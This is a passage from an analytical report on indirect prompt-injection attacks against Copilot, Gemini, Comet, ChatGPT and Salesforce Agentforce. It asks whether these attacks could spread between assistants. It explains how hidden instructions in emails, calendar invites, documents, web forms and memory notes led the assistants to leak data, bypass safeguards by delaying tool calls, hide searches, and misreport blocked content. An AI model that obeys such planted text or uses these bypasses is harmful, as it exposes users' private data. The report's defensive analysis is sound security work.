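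Rehberger calls this attack zero-click, although the victim has to open the attacker's document, which EchoLeak did not require. But the attack went further than EchoLeak in one way, because Copilot searched for the data the attacker wanted instead of taking what was already in the context.

The security firm Varonis found the three attacks that start with a link. In Reprompt, the link contains a prompt that Copilot runs as though the user had typed it. Copilot had a safeguard against sending personal data to outside addresses, but Varonis found that it covered only the first request. When the researchers told Copilot to do everything twice, it removed a test phrase from the first request but sent it in the second. The attacker's server could then reply with new instructions, each based on what Copilot had just revealed.

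Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes the closest match to EchoLeak, an attack on the business product (CVE-2026-42824). A prompt in a link makes Copilot search the user's mail and put the title of a message, which may contain a login code, into the address of an image. Microsoft's filter turned such images into harmless text only once the answer was complete, but the browser requested the image while the answer was still appearing. The request went to Bing's search-by-image service, a permitted domain, and Bing fetched the attacker's address. Bing was on the list of permitted domains that Aim Labs published in 2025, so the same kind of relay was available on another Microsoft service a year after the Teams one became public.

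In CoSnitch, an undocumented setting in a link makes Copilot Personal run the attacker's prompt as soon as the page loads. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) says the researchers learned of the setting from Copilot, which mentioned it while explaining why such an attack would not work. The prompt reads the victim's connected accounts, such as Gmail, and has Copilot "summarise" a web address that contains the results. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* lists the flaw as CVE-2026-24301. Microsoft took about eight months to fix it.

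*RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開* (HeadTopics, 2026) describes ChatMate, an attack that the security firm Rubrik found. Hidden instructions in an uploaded document made Copilot break out of its sandbox, the closed environment where it runs code. The sandbox had no internet connection, but the machine it ran on did. The attacker could then type questions to the victim's Copilot from another screen and read the answers.

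In the most recent report, *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, from December, Antipov (2026) describes three more zero-click flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak and says the victim doesn't even have to open the email.

This type of flaw has returned, though mostly through new gaps. Microsoft closed each route after researchers reported it, and the next attack used another part of the page or another Microsoft server. One reason, according to Rehberger, is that Copilot runs inside many Microsoft apps and sites with different content security policies. Some policies seem to contain domains that individual employees had added.

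The number of disclosures doesn't show that Copilot has become less secure, because EchoLeak's publicity probably led more researchers to examine it.

### How far EchoLeak went towards spreading

EchoLeak completed two of the five steps, entry and compliance. Any outsider could get text into Copilot's context with one email, if the recipient asked Copilot a suitable question. The evidence for compliance is stronger than in Morris II, because the model followed the email's instructions inside a commercial product with Microsoft's classifier in place.

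EchoLeak included no attempt at writing, copying or renewal. Copilot's answer appeared only on Ben's screen and the stolen data went only to the attacker, so nothing reached a place where Chloe's assistant would read it.

An attacker could still have used EchoLeak against a whole company by stealing any colleagues' addresses in Copilot's context and sending each colleague the same email, but the attacker would have had to send every copy.

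To make the prompt spread by itself, the attacker would have needed a way to write to other people. Reddy and Gujral state that Copilot could not send email on its own, so the payload would have had to get into text that Ben sends or shares himself, such as a reply or report he asks Copilot to draft. Ben looks at a draft before he sends it, so the attack would have lost EchoLeak's best protection against discovery, which was that the leak happened inside an image request that nobody reads.

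The payload would also have needed an instruction to reproduce itself, and RAG spraying makes reproduction harder. The search splits the long email into passages, so the model may see only the one about parental leave. An exact copy of that passage would have one heading, and Chloe's Copilot would probably retrieve it only if she also asked about leave. To match as many queries as the original email, the payload would have to make the model write a new set of headings around each copy. That would make the model more likely to make mistakes and Ben much more likely to notice the added text. Aim Labs needed only one mailbox to demonstrate theft, and Ravia describes no test of whether Copilot would reproduce the instructions or whether a second employee's Copilot would follow them.

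## Calendar invitations that took control of Gemini

EchoLeak relied on a search picking one email out of a whole mailbox. A calendar is easier to exploit, because most days have only a few events and an assistant asked "what's on today?" has to read all of them. In August 2025 Nassi, Cohen and Yair published a set of attacks on Google's Gemini that could begin with a meeting invitation. Nassi and Cohen had already built Morris II, and Yair works for the security firm SafeBreach. Their payloads leaked data and made Gemini delete appointments, start a video call and open the windows of a flat.

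### From an event title to an open window

The researchers attacked Gemini's web app, its mobile app and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini. In these products, one language model, the orchestrator, responds to the user, plans the work and hands parts of it to specialised agents. The Calendar agent can read, create and delete events. The Google Home agent controls lights, thermostats, locks and other connected devices. On Android phones, the Utilities agent can open apps and web pages.

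The attacker needs the victim's email address and sends an invitation with the payload in the title. Depending on the user's settings, Google Calendar adds invitations from everyone, only from senders the user knows, or only after the user has responded to the email. *Invitation Is All You Need!* assumes that most people keep the default, which accepts invitations from everyone, but gives no figures. It also notes that a spouse, boss or former friend would count as a known sender and might well want to know where the victim is.

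When the user asks about the day's meetings, the Calendar agent fetches the events and passes them, titles included, to the orchestrator. The malicious title begins with a fake end-of-list marker, so the rest of the title appears to come from outside the list. That text assigns Gemini a role and an action to carry out once the user says something like "thanks". When the user thanks Gemini for listing the meetings, Gemini opens the window.

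An invitation with a title full of instructions would look odd to anyone who saw it. According to Tom's Guide's *Google Calendar bug uses Gemini to take over smart home devices*, an attacker could hide the title by sending six invitations and putting the payload only in the last. The calendar shows five events and keeps the rest behind a "Show more" button, but Gemini reads them all. Five harmless invitations from a stranger might still raise suspicion, but nothing in them would warn the victim about Gemini.

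The researchers call this a "1/2-click" attack because the victim has to ask a question, but it is a kind people ask several times a day. It counts as zero-click because the victim doesn't approve any part of it. The victim must also send a second message after the question. In some scenarios, the researchers set the trigger to any English word of more than two letters, so almost any reply would work. They also expect attacks that need no question at all, against software such as Apple Intelligence, which summarises notifications as they arrive.

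### Why the action waits for a later message

The delay bypasses a safeguard that Rehberger had noticed in November 2023, when Gemini was still called Bard. As he explains in Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*, a payload could make the assistant call its add-ons for flights, hotels and YouTube, but not the one that opens the user's documents and mail. He concluded that Gemini would not call that tool in the same turn (one user message and the assistant's answer) that outside text arrived.

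The restriction ended with the turn, but the outside text stayed in the context window. Rehberger therefore wrote an email instructing Gemini to wait for the user's next request, then find a document about cats in the user's Google Drive and print it. He had Gemini open the email, then typed another request, and Gemini fetched the document. He calls this *delayed tool invocation*. The payload contains a conditional instruction, and when a harmless message from the user later meets the condition, Gemini treats the tool call as something the user wanted.

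By 2025 Gemini also allowed only the orchestrator to start an agent and kept each agent's working context private, so a hijacked Calendar agent couldn't call the Home agent directly. But the orchestrator has to receive the Calendar agent's output, which contains the hostile title. After the "thanks", the orchestrator starts the Home agent itself, which the rule allows. Expert Insights' *Google's Gemini AI Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar Invites* also credits the delay with defeating Google's limits on chains of agents.

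In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Rehberger recommends a stricter rule, that once outside text has entered a conversation, every sensitive tool call should need the user's confirmation, however many turns later it comes. This would have caught the window attack. It would also mean frequent confirmation requests, since an assistant that reads mail and calendars handles outside text in nearly every conversation.

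Rehberger reported the technique to Google in 2023, and Google confirmed it was tracking the issue. The damage was limited then because Google had already blocked the use of images to send data out. He warned that the damage would grow if Gemini gained tools that could change data. He later used the same delay to plant false notes in Gemini's memory, an attack Google rated low in both likelihood and impact. When Nassi and colleagues tried the technique, Gemini could change calendars, open web pages and operate household devices.

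### Fourteen scenarios in five classes

The study sorts its attacks by how far the payload gets. In *short-term context poisoning*, the payload changes what Gemini says in the current conversation, and in *long-term memory poisoning*, it enters the notes Gemini keeps about the user. In *tool misuse*, the agent that read the payload carries out the harmful action, as when the Calendar agent deletes an event. *Automatic agent invocation* triggers a different agent, such as Google Home. *Automatic app invocation* opens another app on the phone and works only on Android.

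| Class | Result | Assistant | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Abusive messages | Google Assistant | High |
| Short-term context poisoning | Spam for a Kickstarter project | Mobile app | Medium |
| Short-term context poisoning | Phishing link | Google Assistant | Very high |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Disinformation in later conversations | Web app | Low |
| Tool misuse | Deleted or added calendar events | Web app | Medium |
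| Automatic agent invocation | Opened windows | Mobile app | Critical |
| Automatic agent invocation | Boiler switched on | Mobile app | High |
| Automatic agent invocation | Lights switched on or off | Mobile app | High |
| Automatic app invocation | File downloaded to the phone | Mobile app | Medium |
| Automatic app invocation | User's location | Google Assistant | High |
| Automatic app invocation | Video of the user over Zoom | Mobile app, Google Assistant | Critical |
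| Automatic app invocation | Theft of meeting details | Mobile app | Very high |
| Automatic app invocation | Theft of emails | Mobile app | Critical |
| Automatic app invocation | Worm | Mobile app | Critical |

Most of the scenarios in the last class depend on Gemini opening a web address. To steal meeting details, the researchers sent two invitations. One made Gemini include in its answer a web address containing the names of the day's events, and the other made Gemini open that address when the user said "thanks". The server at that address received the titles of six meetings. Opening a web address also reveals the phone's IP address, which gives a rough location, and the page can start a download. In the video scenario, Gemini opened a link to the attacker's Zoom meeting, and the Zoom app started streaming video of the victim.

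In the email theft demonstration, a hostile subject line made Gemini put the subject of another message into a web address, so the attacker received that subject line but not the message itself. This could still do harm if the subject contained a login code, which is the case SearchLeak exploited in Copilot. But the "critical" rating is for the theft of emails in general, which the demonstration didn't show.

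The paper says that the researchers filmed all 14 scenarios, but it describes no demonstration for three of them. For disinformation through memory, it relies on Rehberger's earlier work. It infers phishing from the spam test, in which Gemini displayed a link the attacker chose, and it presents the worm as an extension of the email theft. The other 11 scenarios worked against Google's public products, on the researchers' own accounts and in their own homes. This is much stronger evidence about Gemini than the mock assistants of 2023 could give. But the paper gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how often an attacker would fail.

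### How the researchers rated the risk

The researchers rated the threats using an adapted version of ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for assessing cybersecurity risks in cars. They gave each threat a level for its financial, operational, safety and privacy impact and kept the highest. Open windows count as critical because someone could photograph the victim at home, while the chance of a burglary counts only as severe.

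Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. A typical invitation attack needs an ordinary laptop (3), a computing graduate's skills (2), no special moment (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and an everyday question from the victim (2):

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

A threat that scores 2.4 or more is rated "very likely". Phishing is rated only "likely" because the victim has to type in private details, which scores 0 instead of 2. A matrix then combines likelihood and impact. For example, a very likely threat of moderate impact is rated high.

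These scores measure how easily someone could attempt the attack. They don't account for how often Gemini follows the injected instructions or how many people would want to open a stranger's windows, so a "very likely" rating doesn't predict how common such attacks will be.

The paper rates 73% of the threats high or above, but its text lists four critical, two very high and four high, which is 10 out of 14, or 71%. The 73% figure fits 11 out of 15, and the table of threats has 15 entries if the Zoom attack is counted once for each assistant. The abstract of the researchers' talk, also called *Invitation Is All You Need!*, mentions 15 exploitations, so it probably uses the same count. Their project page lists only nine outcomes, all of which are in the table. The differences seem to come only from how the attacks were counted.

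### Google's changes

The researchers reported the attacks on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to prepare defences. In a June 2025 statement, Google listed three main changes. Gemini would ask for explicit approval before risky operations on Workspace data, across apps or on devices. Google also improved its detection of suspicious web addresses and deployed classifiers that look for malicious instructions in outside content. It then re-ran the researchers' prompts with many variations and reported that the defences held.

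The approval step is the defense best suited to these attacks, because a user who types "thanks" and is asked about opening the window will notice that something is wrong. However, the evidence that these defenses work comes from Google's own testing. Google's statement also describes the techniques as "theoretical", which is hard to reconcile with the videos the researchers had sent the company.

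Nassi and colleagues recalculated the risk with their recommended defences in place. These defences, which overlap with Google's, include user confirmation, limits on chains of tool calls, and a comparison of what Gemini does with and without the outside data. The researchers judged that an attacker would then need a cluster of graphics processors, doctoral-level skills, knowledge of how Google built the defences and months of work. This lowered the likelihood score to about 1.17, rated "unlikely", and reduced the critical threats to medium.

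That result is fragile, because "moderately likely" starts at 1.2. If the bypass needed only a computing graduate rather than someone with a doctorate, the score would rise to 1.33 and the same threats would be rated high again. The researchers also based the scores on estimates of what a bypass would take, without attacking an assistant that had the defences in place.

### Between apps, or between people

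*Invitation Is All You Need!* describes the jump from Gemini to Zoom or the browser as "on-device lateral movement". In network security, lateral movement usually means going from one compromised machine to another. Here the payload reaches more of the victim's own apps, with more permissions, but doesn't affect anyone else's assistant. The abstract of the talk calls this "inter-device", which could easily mislead readers into thinking the attack passed from phone to phone. The project page is clearer because it contrasts this movement with that of Morris II, which it describes as passing between different users' AI applications.

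Of the five steps, the invitation attacks achieved entry and compliance. They came close to writing, because the researchers made Gemini add and delete events in the victim's calendar. But the paper doesn't mention guests on the new events or a shared calendar, and it reports no copying or renewal. The worm promised in the talk's abstract appears in the paper only as a proposed extension of the email theft, in which Gemini itself passes nothing on.

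The paper also says that scaling the attack takes negligible effort, since the attacker only has to invite more people. However, Google could end a large campaign by blocking the sender.

### Gemini writes an event that the attacker can read

The application security firm Miggo published another calendar attack on 19 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026). This time the payload was in the event's description instead of its title. CyberInsider explains that the victim first had to ask Gemini something like "Am I free on Saturday?", although SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* says the attack worked "without user interaction". To answer the question, Gemini read every entry for Saturday, including the attacker's.

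The payload told Gemini to summarise all the meetings on a particular date, including private ones, and to create a new event called "free" with the summary in its description. Gemini then told the user that the slot was free, Android Authority reports. The attacker opened the new event and read the summary. The attack used no hidden image and sent no request to an outside server, so a filter for suspicious web addresses would have found nothing. The instructions were also in ordinary language, which makes them hard for conventional security software to recognise.

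In Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026), Miggo's head of research, Liad Eliyahu, attributes the flaw to the integration itself, because Gemini automatically reads and interprets event data to be helpful. Google confirmed the flaw and added protections. Half a year earlier, it had announced an approval requirement for risky operations on Workspace data. If Miggo ran its test after that announcement, either creating an event didn't count as risky or the payload got past the check.

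This is the first attack described so far in which a commercial assistant left text where another person could read it. Gemini used the calendar as a channel between two people, so the attack completed the entry and compliance steps and much of the writing step.

The attack did not copy itself. The new event contained a summary of meetings written by the model, and none of the attacker's instructions. Suppose Ben, the wholesaler's buyer, is the victim, and his colleague Chloe can see the event. If her Gemini reads it, it finds a list of Ben's appointments but no instructions to follow, so the attack exposes Ben's private information without spreading to Chloe.

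To spread the attack, Gemini would have had to copy the instructions into the new event, alongside the summary or in place of it. That step looks small, since the description field had already held the payload once. It is unknown whether Gemini would have copied the instructions accurately or whether Google's classifiers would have let them through a second time. The Morris II experiments make accurate copying plausible, but they used a different application.

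Accounts differ on how the attacker could see the new event. Malwarebytes' *Malicious Google Calendar invites could expose private data* (2026) reports that the attacker could read it if it was visible within the organisation or to anyone with the invite link. TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites* reports that Gemini added the attacker to the event.

The two versions are about equally useful for theft, but they differ greatly in how the attack could spread. If the event is only visible to colleagues, it stays on Ben's calendar, and Chloe's Gemini would presumably read it only when she asked about Ben's availability. If Gemini can add guests, it could add Chloe, and she would receive the event as an invitation from a colleague. A calendar that accepts only known senders would probably let it in, and her Gemini would then load it into its context window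 when she asked about that day. None of the accounts describes a test of this with a second victim.

Calendars have one advantage over mailboxes for an attacker. The Morris II worm was more likely to be retrieved when its text closely matched what the user was writing about. Gemini looked up calendar events by date, so the attacker only had to guess which day the victim would ask about, not the subject of the question.

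### PleaseFix: an invitation that controlled a browser

Products other than Google's were also vulnerable to this kind of invitation. Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has a built-in agent that reads pages and clicks on things for users, inside accounts they are already logged in to. In March 2026 the security firm Zenity disclosed PleaseFix, a family of flaws in Comet and similar browsers (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

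The victim receives an invitation with ordinary meeting details at the top and the payload after a long gap in the description. When the victim asks Comet to accept the meeting, the agent reads the whole description. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* explains that the payload imitated parts of the format Comet uses for buttons and internal reminders, so the agent treated the attacker's text as part of both the page's controls and its own task. The agent then went to the attacker's website, where it found a second set of instructions.

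In one version, Comet read files on the victim's computer and sent out their contents by loading a web page with the data in its address. Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser* says that this took less than a minute. Comet raised internal safety warnings along the way, but it had already sent the data by the time it detected the problem.

The other version targeted 1Password, a password manager that works with Comet through a browser extension. In the configuration Zenity tested, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours and signed the browser in to the 1Password website automatically. Comet searched the vault, revealed a stored password and sent it to the attacker. It then changed the 1Password account's own password and collected the email address and Secret Key needed to log in on a new device. Multi-factor authentication would have stopped the attacker from logging in to the account, but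 not from stealing individual passwords.

The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* stresses that the victim does nothing after asking Comet to handle the appointment. Zenity calls the attack zero-click, but that label is more debatable here than with Gemini. The victim never sees or approves the theft, but does ask the agent to accept this particular invitation, which someone wary of strangers might not do. Malwarebytes advises people to decline or ignore invitations from unknown senders. Ignoring the invitation would have stopped the Comet attack, but not the Gemini attacks if the calendar added invitations automatically.

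Zenity says that the file flaw was fixed before publication. According to *Researchers Detail Calendar-Invite Hijacks in Agentic Browsers After Comet Fix*, a Particle.news summary of press coverage, Perplexity issued a first fix on 23 January 2026, Zenity's researchers got around it, and further patches followed in February. Perplexity improved its detection of injections, made the agent ask for confirmation more often, and let companies bar it from sensitive sites. 1Password added settings that turn off automatic sign-in and require approval before the extension fills in a password, but users have to switch them on. Asking for approval is not always enough, since Zenity reports that another attack in the family worked on Anthropic's Claude in a mode that asks before acting.

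The attack on Comet achieved entry and compliance, and Comet changed the victim's password account. But the stolen data went only to the attacker, and Zenity describes no copying or renewal. Comet can also write to more places, because an agent that can click through the victim's logged-in accounts could in principle use webmail or a shared calendar without a special connector.

The two-stage payload could also make the attack easier to copy. An invitation that only has to lead the agent to a website can be short, and short text is easier for a model to reproduce exactly. But every copy would depend on the same website, so taking it down would disable them all.

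## Shared documents and forms that carried hidden instructions

A file in a shared store can reach everyone who searches that store, whereas a calendar invitation reaches only its guests. Companies connect assistants to shared drives, chat channels and customer databases so that staff can ask questions about their contents. Outsiders can often add to these places too, as when suppliers share documents or strangers fill in web forms. Between August 2025 and September 2026, security firms used such documents and forms to get private data out of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini Enterprise and Salesforce's Agentforce.

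### How an outsider's file becomes company knowledge

An assistant's search software usually indexes a shared drive in advance and records who may open each file. When a user asks about next year's budget, the software first excludes files that user can't open, then picks the best matches for the model.

This check keeps the payroll out of Chloe's answers but, like Copilot's, doesn't depend on who wrote the text. An outsider's document passes because sharing it with Chloe gave her permission to read it. The model then receives the outsider's paragraph about budgets next to one from the finance department, and may treat both as company information.

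Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, explains that Slack's assistant, Slack AI, searched public messages, the user's private messages and uploaded documents together. The security firm PromptArmor gave the example of a user who kept an API key (a password that lets one program use another) in a private channel. Instructions posted in a public channel could make Slack AI show that user a link with the key in its address. The attack was one-click because the key leaked only if the user clicked the link.

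A shared file with hidden instructions can affect anyone with access until somebody deletes it, whereas a hostile email affects one mailbox. An attacker who owns an online document can also edit it after sharing, so if the first instructions fail, they can try new ones without sending anything else.

### GeminiJack: a document about budgets

Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies, has access to Gmail, Docs, Calendar and other Google services. The AI security firm Noma Security found a flaw in it in June 2025 and told Google the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. The flaw also affected Vertex AI Search, a Google Cloud product for building search tools. Noma named the attack GeminiJack and made it public on 8 December 2025.

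An attacker could hide instructions in a document, an email or a calendar invitation. In the example Noma gave SecurityWeek, the attacker shares a Google Doc about budgets without triggering a notification. When an employee later runs an ordinary search on the subject, the search retrieves the Doc and Gemini follows the instructions in it. The employee never has to open the Doc or know that it exists.

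SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* describes the attack as needing no user interaction, but an employee still has to run a search. The attack is zero-click in the same sense as EchoLeak. Budgets are a good subject for the attacker's document because many employees will ask about them.

The payload could include instructions for Gemini to send files to an outside email address or website, according to Security Boulevard's *Indirect Malicious Prompt Technique Targets Google Gemini Enterprise* (2025). Sasi Levi, who leads security research at Noma, warned that entire document repositories were at risk. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* also lists emails and calendars among the possible losses. The employee's question therefore triggered the theft but did not limit it to budget files.

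Noma calls the flaw an architectural weakness, and Expert Insights' *GeminiJack Flaw Shows How A Single Poisoned Workspace File Could Hijack Enterprise* (2025) locates it in the retrieval pipeline, the software that finds passages and passes them to the model. Google seems to have made its repair there, since Rankiteo's *Noma Security*, an automatically compiled incident record, lists changes to how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search interact with Google's retrieval and indexing systems. If that is right, Google changed how content reaches the model, whereas Microsoft's repairs to Copilot mostly blocked routes by which data could leave. Rankiteo's description is too brief to show whether an outsider's document can still reach the model.

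Google fixed the flaw before anyone reported harm, so OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) classes it as a hazard (a plausible risk) rather than an incident.

### AgentFlayer: a file that sent ChatGPT looking for passwords

Zenity presented AgentFlayer, a set of attacks on business assistants, at the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2025. The attack on ChatGPT became public on 6 August, according to OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025). The attack used Connectors, a new feature at the time that let ChatGPT search services such as Google Drive, SharePoint and GitHub.

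Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack in which the attacker hides instructions in a document in tiny white type. The victim uploads the document to ChatGPT and asks for a summary. The hidden text begins with a fake end-of-file marker, much like the fake end of a list in the Gemini calendar attack, so that what follows seems to come from outside the document. The text then tells ChatGPT to forget the summary and search the victim's Google Drive for API keys.

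ChatGPT tends to resist requests for sensitive information, so the researchers put the request in a story about a developer who needs the keys before a deadline. They also told ChatGPT not to mention the search.

The researchers extracted the keys by putting them in an image address, as in EchoLeak. Their first attempt failed because ChatGPT checks each image address with an OpenAI service before displaying the image, and the service rejected their test server. It accepted addresses on Azure Blob, Microsoft's cloud storage, where anyone can rent space. The researchers stored an ordinary picture there and turned on logging. When ChatGPT displayed the picture, the log recorded the full address, including the keys. Aim Labs had needed a Microsoft server to relay its stolen data, but Zenity's researchers could read theirs in their own account's log.

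Accounts differ on what the victim had to do. Zenity Labs calls the attack "0click" because nothing more is needed after the upload. But uploading the attacker's file is an action, so this version is one-click by the definition used here. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reports that sharing the document with the victim was enough. TechSpot similarly writes that ChatGPT would leak the keys the next time the victim used it with Connectors on.

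A shared document could plausibly make the attack zero-click if ChatGPT retrieved it while searching the Drive. But the published payload fits an upload better, because it tells ChatGPT to ignore the current document and look for keys in the Drive. In the demonstration, the victim uploaded the document containing the instructions, and ChatGPT retrieved the stolen data through the connector.

OpenAI had the address check because it already knew that images could be used to steal data. Zenity Labs' post describes how the researchers got past the check but doesn't mention a fix for the Azure route. The post reports one successful demonstration, which stole API keys from Google Drive. It also claims that the attack would work on any other connected service, which is reasonable because they all feed the same model, but it doesn't demonstrate this.

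### SalesBleed: instructions in a sales enquiry

An outsider can submit text through a web form without sharing anything with an employee. Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, and its Web-to-Lead feature saves enquiries from a company's public website directly in the customer database as "leads", or records of possible customers. AI agents on Salesforce's Agentforce platform can read leads and act on them for sales staff.

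Noma had attacked Agentforce through these forms a year before SalesBleed, in an exploit called ForcedLeak. The instructions went into the form's description field, which holds about 42,000 characters, many times the length of the payload used on ChatGPT. The stolen data went to a domain on Salesforce's list of trusted addresses (The Hacker News, 2025). The domain's registration had lapsed, and anyone could buy it for about $5. Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 and Salesforce fixed it on 8 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025).

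Zenity Labs published SalesBleed on 24 September 2026. The attack again began with a Web-to-Lead form. The hostile lead sits in the database until an employee asks Agentforce to process it, and Agentforce then reads the attacker's text as part of the task. In Zenity's test setup, the agent that handled leads could also read the Accounts table, so the payload had it collect company names and deal sizes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* quotes Zenity's warning that the payload could have requested any data the agent's query tool could reach.

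Salesforce's Trusted URLs control should have blocked links and images from unapproved domains, but Antipov (2026) reports in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* that it mishandled some domain endings and special character sequences. The researchers used this to get data out. Agentforce could show the employee an image whose address contained the data, or it could put a link into Slack, which automatically contacts linked sites to build a preview. Agentforce sometimes told the employee that security policy had blocked the content when the data had already been sent out.

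In Antipov's account, SalesBleed works only after an employee asks Agentforce about the lead, although Infosecurity Magazine describes the attack as needing no interaction from the victim. Sales staff use Agentforce to ask such questions, so SalesBleed is zero-click in the same sense as GeminiJack. The lead also stays in the table, so the instructions could take effect on any later request about it.

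The third flaw was in Agentforce's standard action for replying in a Slack thread, which could post without asking the user and without showing clearly who had prompted the message. Zenity's researchers used it to post phishing messages in a company's internal Slack. A colleague would have seen a message from the company's own agent, with no sign that a stranger had supplied the wording through a web form.

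*Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) gives the fullest timeline. Zenity reported the flaws on 1 June 2026. Zenity confirmed the Trusted URLs fix on 19 August and the labelling of Slack messages on 20 August. By 21 September it had confirmed all the fixes, including a requirement that users approve Slack posts. Infosecurity Magazine dates the first fix to 18 August, probably because Salesforce made the change a day before Zenity checked it. The flaws have no CVE number, and 三村 found no public evidence that anyone had used them against real companies.

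### Whether a poisoned document could have produced another

A prompt can spread through a shared store only if the assistant has permission to create or edit something that other people's assistants will search.

As Zenity Labs describes them, ChatGPT's connectors could search files, pull in data and answer questions, but not edit documents. The hidden text could reach another document only if the victim put it there, for instance by pasting ChatGPT's answer into a report. Zenity Labs notes that a malicious employee could add the instructions to every document they could access. A self-copying prompt would make the assistant do this instead, so the assistant would need permission to edit those documents.

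Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* lists drafting emails, generating content and automating workflows among Gemini Enterprise's uses. That doesn't establish whether instructions found during a search could trigger those functions. If Gemini could send files to an outside email address, as Security Boulevard's account implies, it could presumably have emailed a colleague too. But Noma presented GeminiJack as a way to steal data.

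An attacker may not need copies to reach a whole company, because one document shared with all staff can affect anyone who searches for its subject. A second copy in the same drive would reach mostly the same people, though it could match different questions or remain after the original is deleted. Copying matters more when the new text is stored where different people can read it, such as another department's channel or a customer's drive.

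An attack on Salesforce's Einstein came closest to spreading on its own, because one record caused the assistant to change others. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* summarises the attack, another AgentFlayer demonstration, in which crafted CRM entries made Einstein redirect customer contacts to the attacker's domains. The Decoder doesn't mention any instructions in the changed records for another assistant to read.

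With SalesBleed, text from a public form led an agent to post in a Slack channel, which has different readers from the customer database. The attacker also chose the post's purpose, whereas Gemini's "free" calendar event contained only a summary of the victim's meetings. Assistants can read channels too. In IT-Online's *Sanctioned AI agents, not hackers, leaking credentials between departments* (2026), Heino Gevers of the security firm Mimecast describes an employee pasting a password into a shared workspace, where another department's assistant later indexes it. Gevers is promoting his company's view of the risk and gives no documented case, but an instruction could reach the assistant this way as easily as a password.

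SalesBleed got its instructions into an assistant, and the assistant followed them. In any company where another assistant read the Slack channel, the attack also put a message where that assistant would read it. That phishing message was aimed at people and did not contain the payload. To spread, the attack would have needed a Slack post that carried the payload and a second assistant with its own permission to write. Zenity's demonstration did not involve a second assistant. Since the September repair, a user who reads the post before approving it could also notice if it were full of instructions.

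## Instructions stored in an assistant's memory

Assistants with a memory feature keep notes about the user and load them into later conversations. An injected note therefore doesn't depend on what the user asks, and it can keep working after the user deletes the document it came from. By contrast, a hostile sales lead affects Agentforce only when an employee asks about it, and a hostile document about budgets affects Gemini only when a search returns it. Rehberger demonstrated memory injection on ChatGPT in 2024, and he and others have since done it to Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot products. Ordinary companies now try something similar to promote themselves.

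### How ChatGPT saves and reloads a note

*Hypomnemata and the New Industrialization of Memory in GenAI* (Dobson, 2026) describes chatbot memory as selected summaries of earlier conversations that the software puts into the context window beside the current prompt. The language model reads these summaries afresh each time, and saving one doesn't alter the model.

When OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT, Rehberger had the chatbot print its system prompt to see how the feature worked. According to Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, the prompt began with a tool called "bio", which the model calls to save a note, and ended with the notes saved so far. When the model saves a note, the app displays "Memory updated" with the answer, and the user can click those words to read the note.

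ChatGPT's memory feature is on by default, according to *HackedGPT*, a November 2025 study by the security firm Tenable. It saves what the user asks it to remember, and sometimes other details that the model rates as important. Notes can also concern the format of answers, and one of Tenable's test notes was an instruction to use emojis. An instruction to include a particular image in every answer has much the same form, but the image may carry data to an attacker.

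Saving a sentence to memory also obscures where it came from. A sentence on a web page reaches the model as outside content, which developers train models to distrust. Once ChatGPT has saved it, it arrives with the system prompt, as if it were something the user wants.

OpenAI has probably changed this design since the attacks of 2024 and 2025. PromptQL's *How to Share Context Across ChatGPT, Claude & Other LLMs*, a software vendor's guide, reports that ChatGPT gained a background process called Dreaming on 4 June 2026. Digital Trends' *Your AI Saves Your Details. It Still Doesn’t Remember You* describes an unnamed leading assistant whose support page calls its memory a continually updated synthesis and compares the earlier version to a notepad. The attacks on ChatGPT described below targeted the earlier version. If software now writes memories in the background, an injected sentence might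 be stored without a visible tool call, but none of these researchers tested that.

### False memories from a document, a picture and a web page

In May 2024 Rehberger reported three ways a stranger's text could add memories to ChatGPT. The first used ChatGPT's ability to read files from Google Drive and Microsoft OneDrive. When he referred to a Google Doc containing instructions, ChatGPT saved each bullet point as a separate memory. It then used the false memories in a new conversation. Uploading a picture containing instructions also worked.

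Web pages were harder to exploit because ChatGPT fetched the page but would not call the memory tool. Rehberger first suspected a fixed rule in the software that blocked tool calls once outside text had arrived. He ruled this out with a page that asked for a generated picture and a new memory together, and ChatGPT did both on at least two or three attempts. Delayed tool invocation, which makes the action wait for a later message, also worked a few times. He concluded that the protection was probably in the model's behaviour, or in a second model that looked for instructions, so an attacker could get round it by rewording the request.

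He also made ChatGPT save dozens of false notes at once and delete all the existing ones. In each case the victim had to bring the attacker's document, picture or page into the conversation. The picture attack is therefore one-click, and so are the document and page attacks if the victim opens the attacker's material on purpose.
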